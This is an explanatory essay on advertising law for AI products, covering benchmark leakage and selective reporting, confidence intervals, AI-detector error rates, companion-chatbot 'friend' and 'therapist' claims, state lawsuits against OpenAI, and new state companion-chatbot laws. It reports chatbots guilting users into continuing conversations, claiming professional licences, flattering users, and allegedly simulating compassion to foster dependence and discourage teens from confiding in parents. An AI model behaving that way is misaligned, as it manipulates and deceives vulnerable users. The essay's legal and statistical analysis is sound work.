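Companies train models on text from the internet, where published benchmark questions end up. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer without working it out. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark and found that some models did noticeably worse on the new ones, while the leading models did about as well on both. Leaked questions therefore inflate some scores far more than others, which makes them especially damaging to comparisons between models. Lumen's maker probably licenses its model and may not know what is in the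 training data. Its safest course is to commission questions that have never been online, and to switch off web search during the test unless customers have it too.

Selective reporting can make a performance claim misleading even if every test is fair. A developer can run a model on 20 benchmarks and advertise only the four on which it came first. It can also test many versions and publish only the best result, which inflates the score. Suppose Lumen's maker tests 27 versions of its assistant, each on a fresh set of 200 legal questions, and each version would get 94% right in the long run. By luck alone, the best version will usually score about 97%. The developer can avoid this inflation by choosing the best version on one set of questions and advertising its score on another.

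In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released for developers to download. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) later reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch.

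Meta labeled the tested version as experimental, and the votes were real. But a developer choosing a model to build on would assume the second-place ranking applied to the model Meta was offering for download. The label did not disclose that the released model would behave differently. If Meta had been selling Maverick to consumers and using that ranking in its advertisements, the FTC could have brought a fairly simple case.

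A score can also look impressive because the people in the comparison did badly. OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) traced the figure to February sittings of the exam, which attract many people who failed the previous July. It estimated that the same score would put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed. GPT-4 is long out of date and its successors are much stronger, so these estimates don't show what AI can do in 2026, but the method still matters to anyone who advertises a product as better than lawyers. Microsoft's 2018 translation claim had a similar weakness.

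If Lumen's maker wants to claim that its assistant matches a lawyer, it should recruit lawyers who practise in the relevant area, pay them properly, let them use their usual research tools, and give them the same questions as the assistant. Testing against law students who work from memory under a time limit would be cheaper, but it would make the assistant look much better.

### Reporting the uncertainty

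Suppose the company does most of this well. Practising lawyers write 200 new questions about consumer contracts and tenancy, and other lawyers mark Lumen's answers without knowing their source. Lumen gets 188 (94%) right.

Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. A standard way to express this is a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true long-run rate in about 95% of repeated tests. One common formula, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of questions n and the constant z = 1.96:

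(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.94 and n = 200, the result is 93.2% plus or minus 3.4 points, or about 90% to 96.5%, which excludes the advertised 98%. If Lumen really got 98% of such questions right, it would make 12 or more mistakes in fewer than one in a thousand tests of 200 questions. Sentence C therefore fails. The four-point gap understates the problem, because customers get about six wrong answers in every hundred, three times the advertised rate.

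A small test could have given the 98% claim only weak support anyway. If Lumen had answered 196 of 200 questions correctly, for a score of exactly 98%, the confidence interval would have run from about 95% to 99%. With the same score on 2,000 questions, it would narrow to about 97.3% to 98.5%. No FTC rule sets a required sample size or confidence level, so a company could lawfully publish a score from 200 questions if it disclosed that number and did not claim more precision than the test supports. In the Microsoft decision, NAD took the position that a numerical claim should match the precision of the data behind it.

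The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions were selected, not for lenient marking, leaked questions, or differences between the test questions and those customers ask. A test of 100,000 questions on the wrong subject would have a very narrow interval but still be useless as evidence for the claim.

An average can also hide a low score on the questions that matter most to a buyer. Suppose 150 of the questions were about consumer contracts and Lumen got 147 right, exactly 98%, while the other 50 were about tenancy and it got 41 right. An employee preparing the advertisement could copy the 98% from the company's own spreadsheet and believe it. But the tenancy score is 82%, with an interval of about 69% to 90%, and that is the score relevant to a tenant facing eviction. Advertising the contract score as Lumen's overall accuracy would be the same kind of error as Workado's.

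Comparisons between products need even more caution. Suppose a rival answers the same 200 questions and gets 184 right, four fewer than Lumen. Only the questions that one product got right and the other got wrong help to distinguish them. Suppose Lumen alone was right on ten questions and the rival alone on six. Two equally good products would split 16 such questions at least that unevenly about 45% of the time, so this result is weak evidence for the claim "beats its leading rival." Many AI advertisements have relied on even weaker evidence.

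### Accuracy and the share of flagged essays

For a product that flags something rare, even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a tool catches 98% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of essays by people, so its maker can truthfully call it 98% accurate. If a teacher uses it on 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, it will flag about 49 of those and 19 of the 950 by people. About 28% of the flagged essays will therefore have been written by people.

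| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Written by a student | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies 980 of the 1,000 essays correctly, but 19 of the 68 essays it flags are students' own work, so only about 72% of its flags are correct. A teacher who read "98% accurate" would naturally assume that a flagged student was almost certainly guilty.

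The share of flags that are correct depends on how common machine-written essays are. With the same tool, 98% of flags would be right if half of the essays were machine-written, but only about 33% would be if 1% were. A company that tests on an even mixture, as developers often do for convenience, will overstate how often the flags would be right at a school where most students write their own essays. The FTC's complaint against Workado mentioned the harm to a student wrongly accused of cheating.

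The same arithmetic applies to school weapon scanners, fraud alerts and medical screening tools, because they usually look for something rare. Almost nobody who walks through a school scanner, for example, has a weapon. An advertiser of such a product should give both error rates and say how often a flag is right in a typical setting. "Of 68 essays flagged in a set of 1,000, expect about 19 of the flags to be correct" is less catchy than "98% accurate", but a teacher can see from it that a flag alone doesn't justify punishing a student.

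### Keeping the record and testing again

A company has to show what it knew when it made the claim, which it can't do without records. The FTC's order against Workado sets out what the company must keep for any test it relies on, and other companies could adopt much of the list voluntarily:

- the test plan, any changes to it, and the reasons for the chosen method and measure
- the test data, where it came from, and how much of each kind it contains
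- the steps taken to keep training material out of the test
- the reasons for thinking the data suits the way customers will use the product
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results

Workado, like DoNotPay, must also keep any test, study or complaint that casts doubt on a claim until five years after it last makes the claim. This rule is especially useful against selective reporting, because a company that must keep 26 disappointing results will find it hard to present a favorable 27th as typical. A company under no such order would still be unwise to discard unfavorable results, since its engineers may remember the tests and have to testify about them under oath.

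Both orders require the company to have evidence when it makes a claim, but Workado's is stricter than DoNotPay's about timing. Workado needs evidence when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it, and the evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness". This difference matters for AI products because a supplier can replace the underlying model overnight without telling the company that sells the product.

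Lumen's maker should therefore attach the 94% to a named version and test again whenever the supplier changes the model or the company changes Lumen's instructions or legal database. It could run 50 questions each time and reserve the full test for a large change or a noticeable drop, though 50 questions would miss a decline of a few points. Some of the questions should be new, because engineers who see the same 200 every month will start to fix Lumen's answers to just those 200. An unchanged model can also lose accuracy when a legislature rewrites the rules on deposits, and the company would then be advertising a score that was accurate only under the old law.

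## Selling an AI product as a friend, a professional or a feeling being

Testers can check whether sentence C is true by asking new questions and marking the answers carefully. They have no comparable test for sentence D, "Lumen cares how your day went", because nobody agrees on what result would show that a program cares. The ordinary law of deception still applies, and the proof it requires depends heavily on whether the company sells the product as a friend, a therapist or a being with feelings.

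### The FTC's warning and its inquiry

In *Succor borne every minute*, a June 2024 post on the FTC's business blog, Atleson (2024), of the agency's advertising division, told companies that therapy bots "aren't licensed psychologists", that AI girlfriends "are neither girls nor friends", and that "griefbots", which imitate people who have died, "have no soul". Atleson also warned companies to be honest about the intimate personal information such products collect or infer.

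Companies should not treat the post as current guidance. Wired reported in March 2025 that the FTC had removed its business posts from the Biden years, more than 300 in total, and Atleson's dates from that period. The post was never binding. It explained how staff read Section 5, which has not changed, so removing the posts gave chatbot companies no new freedom.

The FTC has remained interested in the subject under its new leadership. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they design, test, advertise and make money from companion chatbots, and how they protect children. It issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. No findings appear to be public yet. The wait is not surprising, since a similar FTC study of social media and video streaming companies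 took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, to produce a report.

### Claims to be a friend

In autumn 2025 a startup put posters across the New York subway for Friend, a pendant that listens to its wearer and comments by text message. The posters defined a friend as "someone who listens, responds, and supports you". Luka's slogan for Replika, "The AI companion who cares", also used the pronoun "who". Both companies were open about selling AI, so few adults would have thought they were buying human companionship. A company can mostly check the other messages these advertisements convey.

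A company can easily test whether its product answers at any hour, remembers what users told it last week and responds supportively to bad news. A promise to make people less lonely needs a controlled trial, and the published results are mixed. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, by about as much as talking to another person, in experiments that lasted a week at most. A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, with 981 participants, found that those who used ChatGPT most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. An advertiser that got results like De Freitas's with its own product could cite them for a claim about how users feel after a chat, but neither study would support a claim that a companion cures loneliness.

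A friend is also supposed to be on your side, and for years Replika's home page promised a companion "Always on your side". This is probably the riskiest thing a companion company can imply, because its own records may show otherwise. If Luka's engineers tuned the chatbot to lengthen conversations because people who talk longer buy more subscriptions, the company was pursuing its own interest while the user thought they had an ally. In a separate 2025 study of six popular companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues found that more than a third of the replies to users who said goodbye tried to keep them talking, sometimes by using guilt. A company whose app did that would have trouble proving that it was on the user's side, and an investigator could settle the matter without deciding whether the software has feelings.

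The Tech Justice Law Project and two other advocacy groups asked the FTC in January 2025 to investigate Luka, which makes Replika. They alleged that Replika's advertising used invented testimonials and misrepresented research on the app's benefits, and that the app urged users to pay for upgrades in the middle of emotional or sexual conversations. The FTC has brought cases over testimonials and research claims for decades, but the allegation about upgrades is newer and, if true, more troubling.

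Kentucky has sued the maker of Character.AI, a service where people talk to characters created by other users. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state alleges that the service, which has more than 20 million monthly users, is designed to elicit emotional attachment and blurs the line between simulated and real relationships. It also alleges that children can easily get around the age checks and content filters. The attachment argument concerns how the product behaves, so it does not depend on any slogan.

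### Claims to be a licensed professional

The claim that a chatbot is a licensed therapist is the easiest personhood claim to judge. States license only people to practise psychology, so the claim is false however well the chatbot performs on tests.

Careful companies avoid the word "licensed" and use softer ones. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Earkick, a mental health app, had just stopped calling its chatbot "Your empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care". People expect a counsellor to have training, to recognise an emergency and to keep secrets. In court, the law generally protects what a patient tells a therapist, but it gives no such general protection to what someone types into an app. A company that sells an "AI therapist" should therefore tell buyers who can obtain their conversations, even if it has excellent evidence that the product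 helps.

Some evidence of that kind now exists. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College tested their chatbot, Therabot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the people who used it, far more than among those on a waiting list. The trial would support a claim that Therabot reduced symptoms more than waiting did, but not that it is "as good as a therapist", because the researchers did not compare it with one and had staff watching for dangerous messages. Another company could not use the result to support claims about its own app. The FTC's order against DoNotPay covers psychology among other professional services, and the agency would presumably ask any other company that sold a robot psychologist for the same sort of evidence.

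Cases are harder when the chatbot, not the advertiser, makes the claim. Users of Character.AI have created characters called "Therapist" and "Psychologist". In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Character.AI and Meta over chatbots that claimed to hold licences. Character.AI labels such characters with a notice that they are not real people or licensed professionals. Under the FTC's usual approach, that notice is weak if the chatbot contradicts it a minute later when answering a question, because the user will give the answer more weight.

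Character.AI can argue that it sells entertainment, that users wrote the characters, and that it never claimed to offer therapy. This argument is reasonable for a character called "Wizard" but much less persuasive for one called "Therapist" that gives advice to people who say they are depressed. In 2025, a federal judge let a deceptive practices claim proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The claim relied partly on characters presenting themselves as real people, including a therapist. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company is responsible for such statements as it would be for an advertisement.

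### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits, hired the same lawyers and used long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that ChatGPT was safe.

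| What the states challenge | What they allege about it |
|---|---|
| Statements that ChatGPT was safe and suitable for teenagers | OpenAI knew of serious risks, including encouragement of suicide and of delusions |
| Statements that it was "trustworthy and reliable" | These were false; the harms cited include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice |
| The app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ | They helped to create a false appearance of safety |
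| A pledge to devote more computing power to safety research | OpenAI did not keep it |
| Agreeable replies and simulated compassion | OpenAI used them to manipulate users and make them dependent |

Only the last row concerns personhood, and it describes a design feature. The states do not appear to base their case on any advertisement in which OpenAI said that ChatGPT cares about people. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, describes the deception as being about safety.

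The states are concerned about simulated compassion because they think it makes the other dangers worse. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion so that people, including minors, would use it for longer. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or friends. Bad medical advice is more dangerous when the patient trusts its source, and Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* explains that someone who experiences the conversation as a supportive relationship may give its advice more weight than it deserves.

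In June, Florida's Attorney General had made a sharper version of the argument, accusing OpenAI of addicting minors to a tool that "feigns human compassion to collect their data". The state also links the chatbot's manner to revenue, alleging that longer conversations give OpenAI more data and make people more likely to buy subscriptions (Miami Herald, 2026). If so, the simulated compassion was legally material, because it affected what users disclosed and what they paid.

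Words such as "feigns" and "pretending" assume that ChatGPT has no compassion, which the states would struggle to prove but don't have to. They can try to show from internal documents that OpenAI chose the chatbot's manner to keep people talking, which would be damaging to OpenAI whether or not ChatGPT feels compassion.

A chatbot's feigned warmth is difficult to treat as deception because a warm manner isn't obviously a statement of fact. A shop assistant who is friendly to everyone has not deceived a customer who feels liked. The rule against unfair practices fits the allegations better because it does not require a false statement. An argument that the company failed to warn users would also be stronger than one about feigned warmth. Florida contends, according to FindLaw, that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT's ability to mimic human conversation as a major selling point without warning of the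 dangers. To win on that argument, the state would need to prove the promotion, the danger and the missing warning, without having to address the chatbot's inner life.

OpenAI has responded mainly by pointing to safety measures. It said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the teen version limits content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It also cited break reminders and outside experts who review the model's behaviour. The company says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average can hide the few who spend hours a day confiding in it, who are the states' concern. OpenAI also said it was ready to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company",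 which is a reasonable point about policy but not a defence to a charge of deception.

The timing of the incidents may help OpenAI more. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced its version for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The safeguards added in August do not excuse earlier safety claims, but they could persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary.

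Other states are bringing similar cases. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harmful advice and a chatbot it calls addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California followed in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). These are allegations, and no court has yet ruled on whether simulated compassion counts as deception under the law. A group of attorneys general had already sent a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General, to the makers of Replika, Character.AI, Nomi, Claude and other chatbots about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with people.

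### Whether a human-like manner changes trust

The states' argument depends on the claim that people trust a chatbot more when it behaves like a person. Researchers have tested this many times and found qualified support. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein of experiments on human-like cues in text chatbots. The cues had a small positive effect on how people responded, across measures that included trust, rapport and behaviour. The effect varied with the type of cue and the task, and in some settings human-like behaviour made users uneasy or angrier.

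A small average effect supports the states' claims less than their language suggests. It is also what one would expect if most people hardly react and a few react strongly, and the lawsuits are about those few. If a company aimed its product at lonely people or teenagers, the FTC's rule on targeted audiences would allow its marketing to be judged by the effect on that group. But Klein's result doesn't show that a strongly affected group exists, so the states will need evidence about the users they say OpenAI harmed.

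Trust is also different from the belief that a chatbot has a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that knowing a chatbot is a computer program may not stop people from responding as if it had a human-like mind. They compare this to seeing faces in clouds, which people do even though they know the faces aren't there. This is a hypothesis from a literature review, but if it is right, a "this is an AI" notice can correct a false belief about who is talking but may do little for someone who already knows and is attached anyway.

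Freire and colleagues also draw on a distinction between agency and experience, two things people attribute to minds. Agency covers abilities such as planning and communication, and experience covers pain, pleasure and other feelings. A system could have a great deal of one without the other, so a company cannot use its model's mathematics scores, which are evidence of ability, to support a claim that the model feels things.

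### Claims that a product has feelings

Some companies come close to claiming that their products have feelings. Nomi, a companion app, has appeared in the App Store as an "AI Companion with a Soul". Character.AI has advertised "AI that feels alive", which could mean that the characters seem alive to the user or that they experience being alive. Most people would probably understand the first, and people also say that music and cooking have soul, so both phrases might pass as puffery. Luka's older description of Replika, "it genuinely cares about you", is harder to excuse because "genuinely" signals that "cares" is meant literally.

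Suppose a company went all the way and advertised that "Lumen feels happy when you log in". The FTC could build a case without taking any position on machine consciousness:

1. The sentence is an express claim of fact about the product, so the agency presumes that it is material.
2. The company needed a reasonable basis for the claim when it published it.
3. Specialists have no accepted test for feelings in software, and they disagree about whether software could have any.
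4. The company therefore had no reasonable basis, and the advertisement is deceptive even if nobody can prove it false.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious. In 2023 Butlin, Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the features that indicate consciousness under these theories. Other researchers think consciousness requires a living body, in which case no chatbot could have it. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers by Dreksler and colleagues, the median estimates were a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100.

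The FTC expects evidence that qualified people would generally accept, so a company could not support a claim that Lumen has feelings by arguing that it satisfies a respectable theory of consciousness that half the field rejects. POM Wonderful lost even though it had clinical studies of its juice. The company's better argument is that the evidence rule suits fields with agreed methods, and that a court should treat a statement about machine feelings as an opinion. That would protect a philosopher who sincerely holds the opinion, but it should not protect a company that uses it to sell subscriptions, especially if the company's own help pages explain that the product is a language model that predicts text.

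If Lumen's maker prints "Lumen has no feelings", it is also making a factual claim about a question that specialists have not settled, as Atleson did about griefbots. The denial has better support than the opposite claim, since the median researcher surveyed in 2024 thought it very likely true of the systems then available. But those systems were much weaker than the models of 2026, and the same researchers expected the odds to change. Regulators have little reason to pursue a denial, because it seldom persuades anyone to buy. A cautious company can avoid the problem by saying only what it can prove: "Lumen is a computer program, and no accepted test shows that it feels anything."

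#### Statements about model welfare

In April 2025 Anthropic announced research on "model welfare", the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to consider, and said that scientists had not agreed on whether AI could be conscious. That August it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. Supporters see this as candour about an open question. In an essay the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called such work premature and dangerous because it could encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious. More cynical critics regard it as promotion, since suggesting that a product might be conscious makes it sound advanced.

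In advertising law, "we do not know whether our model has experiences" is a claim about the company's uncertainty and the state of the science. It is true if the company is uncertain and has described the research fairly. Readers could still infer something stronger, such as that the model probably has feelings, and a copy test could measure how many do. The statement would be very hard to challenge in a research report that sets out the evidence on both sides. If it were shortened to "it might just be conscious" and placed beside a subscription button, it would be a sales pitch, and the hedge would do little to protect the company.

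If a company accepts a disadvantage because of its stated view, that is some evidence that it is sincere. Letting a model leave a conversation is a small one, because it will annoy some users. But this shows only that the company takes seriously the possibility that the model has feelings, not that the model has them.

#### Role-play

A user can also ask for fiction. If someone tells Lumen to play a sailor's wife writing letters, and Lumen writes "I missed you terribly", nobody has misled them, because they asked for a character. A rule that treated every such sentence as a false claim would ban interactive novels.

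A company can excuse a character's affection as fiction only while the user wants the fiction. The excuse is weak when the company made the loving character the default, when a child is using the product, or when the user stops the story and sincerely asks whether anyone is there. It is weaker still if the character uses the relationship to sell an upgrade, as the groups that complained about Replika allege, because the user then spends real money.

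Companies also need to test whether their chatbots claim to have feelings during role-play. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, studied older ChatGPT models and found that direct questions about inner states often drew denials, such as "I don't have feelings or relationships the way humans do". They then wrote role-play prompts, expecting that a fictional setting would let the models use emotional language. A company that only asked its chatbot "do you have feelings?" would not learn what it says an hour into a romantic role-play, when the user may have half forgotten that it is a chatbot.

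### Lumen and your day

Sentence D mentions no licence or profession, so the company has to defend it as a claim about friendship or feeling. On the mildest reading, "Lumen cares how your day went" means that Lumen asks about the user's day, remembers the answer and responds kindly. The company can test that and may well be able to prove it. On a stronger reading, it means that Lumen acts for the user's benefit. The company's training instructions and the targets it set its engineers would show whether Lumen does. On the literal reading, it means that Lumen has concern for the user, and the company has no evidence for that.

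Whether the literal reading counts depends on the audience. Businesses often say they care, and people discount it. If D ran once in a newspaper for the general public, a court would probably call it puffery or require a survey. The company's position is weaker if D appears in an app that talks every evening to people who live alone, because D then describes something the user seems to see happening. Most people in Colombatto and Fleming's survey thought ChatGPT might have some conscious experience, so a lonely user could reasonably take "cares" literally.

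The company should replace the sentence with "Lumen asks about your day and remembers what you told it." This keeps the part that is useful to buyers, and the company can have evidence for it by the end of the week. It should test the memory on several weeks of real conversations and check that Lumen doesn't try to keep people talking after they say goodnight.

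## Laws on what a chatbot may say about itself

Lumen's maker can replace sentence D in an afternoon, but it has much less control over Lumen's conversations. If a user asks whether Lumen cares about them, the model may say that it does, in words no copywriter wrote or approved. Since 2025, a growing number of American states have regulated such answers. Most require a chatbot's operator to tell users they are talking to a machine, and several forbid the chatbot from claiming to be human.

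### Why legislators moved from advertisements to outputs

An advertisement is the same for everyone who sees it, so a regulator can read it, survey its audience and order the company to change it. A chatbot's output differs for each user, usually comes after the sale, and may be something the user asked for. The ordinary deception test can still apply to it, as the *Garcia* ruling on Character.AI's characters suggests. But a regulator or plaintiff has to show that a reasonable user would have taken the chatbot's statement as fact and that it mattered to them. This is manageable for a statement like "I am a licensed therapist" but very hard for one like "I missed you".

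California's first law on bots, in force since 2019, stayed close to advertising law. It forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It may not cover a companion chatbot that tells a paying subscriber it is human, because the lie may serve neither purpose. The newer laws don't require a link to a sale.

The opening findings of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) justify the law on the grounds that chatbots can hold long, personal and emotionally adaptive conversations that may influence what people believe and do, and that they are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy". Legislators were also reacting to how many children use them. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a Common Sense Media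 survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

The evidence of harm is less settled than the evidence of use. In its analysis of a child-safety bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) pointed to several suicides and called for guardrails. It also acknowledged that the full effects of replacing human connection with AI are unknown, and a company challenging the state's laws would quote that acknowledgement.

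### The number of states

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of California, New York and Hawaii were already in effect. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Two of these states have since passed a second law, California in September and New York in October.

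Other counts differ because they define the subject differently. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), compiled for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, includes laws on chatbots in general and on mental health chatbots, which adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah for a total of fifteen states. Gluck and Fryc have counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

### Five laws compared

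All twelve laws require both a notice that the user is talking to AI and a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. They differ a great deal on what the chatbot may claim.

| Law | Who is covered | Notice | Claims barred | Adults covered? | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | When a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | None about the chatbot's own nature | Yes, for the notice | Injured people, for $1,000 a violation or their losses if greater |
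| Washington HB 2225 | Human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | To anyone: being human. To minors: romance, feigned distress, excessive praise | Yes | The state, and injured people for actual losses |
| New York S9051B | Nearly any generative chatbot | None; a 2025 law requires one every three hours | To minors: being human, alive or emotional; any personal or professional relationship; personal opinions | Yes, until the operator checks their age | The attorney general, for up to $25,000 a violation |
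| Colorado HB26-1263 | Public services that mainly simulate human conversation | First use each day, when asked, and every three hours or always visible | To minors: being human or sentient. To anyone: equivalence to a licensed professional | Yes | The state, for $20,000 a violation |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Chatbots that simulate a sustained human-like relationship | To everyone; every three hours for minors | Mainly emotional manipulation of minors | Yes, for the notice | Injured people, for fixed damages |

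#### Who is covered

The laws generally regulate the operator, meaning the company that makes the chatbot available, so Lumen's maker would be responsible for Lumen even if it licensed the underlying model from a larger laboratory.

A chatbot can legally count as a companion even if it isn't sold as one. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a note from the law firm ZwillGen, expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what the system can do. Washington exempts a customer-service bot only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces outputs likely to stir emotion. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, warns that a company trying to build brand loyalty through a friendly voice agent could easily end up in the regulated category. New York's law doesn't require a relationship. It covers any generative system that gives "ongoing,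 adaptive responses" in ordinary language, except businesses' internal systems and tools that cannot talk about anything outside a narrow purpose.

McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that would exempt some of their key products.

#### Which claims the laws bar

If a chatbot says it is a woman named Clara, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator to tell the user clearly that Clara is artificial. SB 243 does not forbid the claim itself, though other law might. Eichen and Leong explain that Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's rules for minors with a much longer set, including risk assessments and independent audits. Most of those duties begin on 1 July 2027.

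Unlike California, Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when someone asks, and from producing any output that conflicts with the notice. Tobey and colleagues say this goes furthest of the twelve, because other states bar the claim only for minors. But the required notice describes the chatbot as "artificially generated and not human", which does not rule out feelings, so telling an adult "I am an AI and I love you" seems lawful in Washington. With minors, the statute bars chatbots from forming romantic bonds, making users feel guilty for trying to leave, or asking for purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going.

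New York's list is the most ambitious. The State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features". The first is output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is human, is alive or experiences human emotions. Others include personal opinions, flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and any use of personal information the user shared in an earlier session. The attorney general can add features by regulation.

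Because the first item covers fictional characters and the statute has no exception for plays, a 16-year-old who asks a chatbot to read Juliet's lines opposite their Romeo may be asking for something illegal. Washington's rule creates a smaller version of this problem for adults, since a character in a story may well claim to be human, but operators only have to take reasonable measures. New York's definition applies to output "at any point" in a conversation and has no similar provision for reasonable measures, which is harsh on companies that cannot predict every sentence their products will produce.

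New York also departs from the FTC's advertising test, which considers how a reasonable member of the target audience would read a claim. New York's ban on deceiving children about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature" protects even "credulous and unthinking minors." That makes sense for a product that talks to eight-year-olds when they are alone, but it is much harder to defend for 17-year-olds.

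Claims that a chatbot is a professional are regulated separately. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* prohibits an operator from stating that its chatbot's output is provided by, endorsed by or equivalent to the work of certain licensed professionals. Tobey and colleagues note that these include lawyers, dietitians and health care providers. Because the rule covers the company's own statements, it would apply to advertising slogans as well as to what the chatbot says in conversation. Tobey and colleagues also found at least eight state laws devoted to mental health chatbots.

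#### Whether adults are covered

New York's law is about minors, but it lets an operator provide the banned features only to users it has established aren't minors, using an approved method. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" doesn't count. A chatbot company that checks nobody's age must therefore remove the features for all its New York users. Adam's Law similarly requires operators to either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child.

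Under those rules, adults who want a companion chatbot must either prove their age, which some will be reluctant to do for a product they find embarrassing, or accept a chatbot designed for children. New York requires operators to offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either does not rely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the age data afterwards.

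#### Who can sue

California lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Oregon also sets fixed damages, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. Fixed damages matter because a person who spent three hours believing a chatbot was a real therapist may have trouble putting a dollar amount on the harm.

Washington treats violations as breaches of its consumer protection act, which lets private plaintiffs sue. The bill does not provide fixed damages, according to LexBlog. The act covers injuries to "business or property", so someone who bought upgrades for a chatbot that claimed to be human has a clearer case than someone whom the chatbot left distraught, even though legislators justified the law by emotional harm.

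New York, by contrast, leaves enforcement to the attorney general instead of allowing private suits. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would have let individuals sue for punitive damages. Under the signed text, the attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

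### Whether a chatbot's output is commercial speech

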